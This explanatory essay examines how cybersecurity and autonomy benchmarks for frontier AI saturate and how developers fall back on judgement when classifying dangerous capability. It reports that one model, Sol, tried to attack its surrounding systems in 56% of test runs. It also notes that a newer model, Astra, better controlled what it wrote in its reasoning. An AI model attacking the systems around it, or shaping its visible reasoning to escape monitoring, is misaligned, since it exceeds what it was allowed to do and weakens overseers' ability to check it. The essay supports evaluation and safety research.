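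Astra soon produced the kind of clean result that METR had warned about. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task, Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. On a behaviour test like this, a perfect score is the reassuring outcome. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and later warned that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

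### How cybersecurity tests ran out

By early 2026, Anthropic could no longer use its cybersecurity tests to track progress, because Opus 4.6 had saturated all of them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports on Armadin, a company that uses AI agents to attack its clients' systems and find weaknesses. Its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, though with extra training and human expertise. High scores may not always reflect hacking skill. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, suggests that if everyone scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark.

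Saturation also hid a difference between two of the strongest models. Some people concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview at hacking, partly because many of the tests they used were nearly saturated, and partly because some results came from an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer ones with more headroom. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3–13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1–5 months).

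To combine the benchmarks, Epoch AI had to estimate the highest score a model could achieve on each one. In ExploitGym, for example, models try to turn 898 known flaws into working attacks, but its makers estimated that this is possible for only 60–70% of the flaws. Epoch AI set the ceiling at 65%, so a raw score of 52% counts as 80% of what a model could achieve.

Evaluators have since turned to longer simulated attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute built two simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a whole attack by itself, and Mythos Preview completed the harder one in 3 of 10 attempts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* says that even tests like these may soon be saturated if the networks have no defenders, and recommends adding active defenders.

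No unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations reported. In May 2026, soon after some of them gained access to Mythos Preview, the number was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

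### From "cannot rule out" to a demonstration

OpenAI's assessment of Astra was at first precautionary, but in less than a month it rested on positive evidence. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

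OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks that Epoch AI had called unsaturated in June. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on it and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra target a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

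Those attacks are much better evidence of the dangerous ability than the perfect score, because nobody had published the answers and the targets were real software. Deciding whether they met the definition still took some judgement, since it requires success against many systems.

### Is this measurement or judgement?

Mowshowitz objects that companies have let judgement replace measurement. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agrees that Anthropic could release the model but argues that the company's formal testing system has broken down. In July, he complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were still fully saturated and that he saw no sign of a fix.

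By November, the same problem affected a decision about autonomous AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes Anthropic's conclusion that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for such research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up this research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Mowshowitz also asks what higher score would have triggered the next biological threshold.

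If a company doesn't state in advance which result would change its decision, outsiders can't check whether it has kept to its policy. But setting a threshold also involves judgement. In a trial where experts wrote laboratory protocols with a model's help, Anthropic's threshold had been an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18. After consulting experts, it lowered this to 1.8, which is harder for a model to reach. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the change didn't affect the result.

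The objection has much less force when judgement leads to more caution. A company doesn't need to prove that a model is dangerous before it applies safeguards. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 21%, as it was after the uninformative pass in the earlier example, safeguards are worth having whenever the harm they would prevent is more than about five times the burden they impose. That burden can be considerable. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

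A cautious developer still needs measurements. Once OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, it had to show that the safeguards were good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a set of tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Tests of safeguards can saturate too, and OpenAI has already retired two that measured resistance to malicious instructions because recent models did so well on them.
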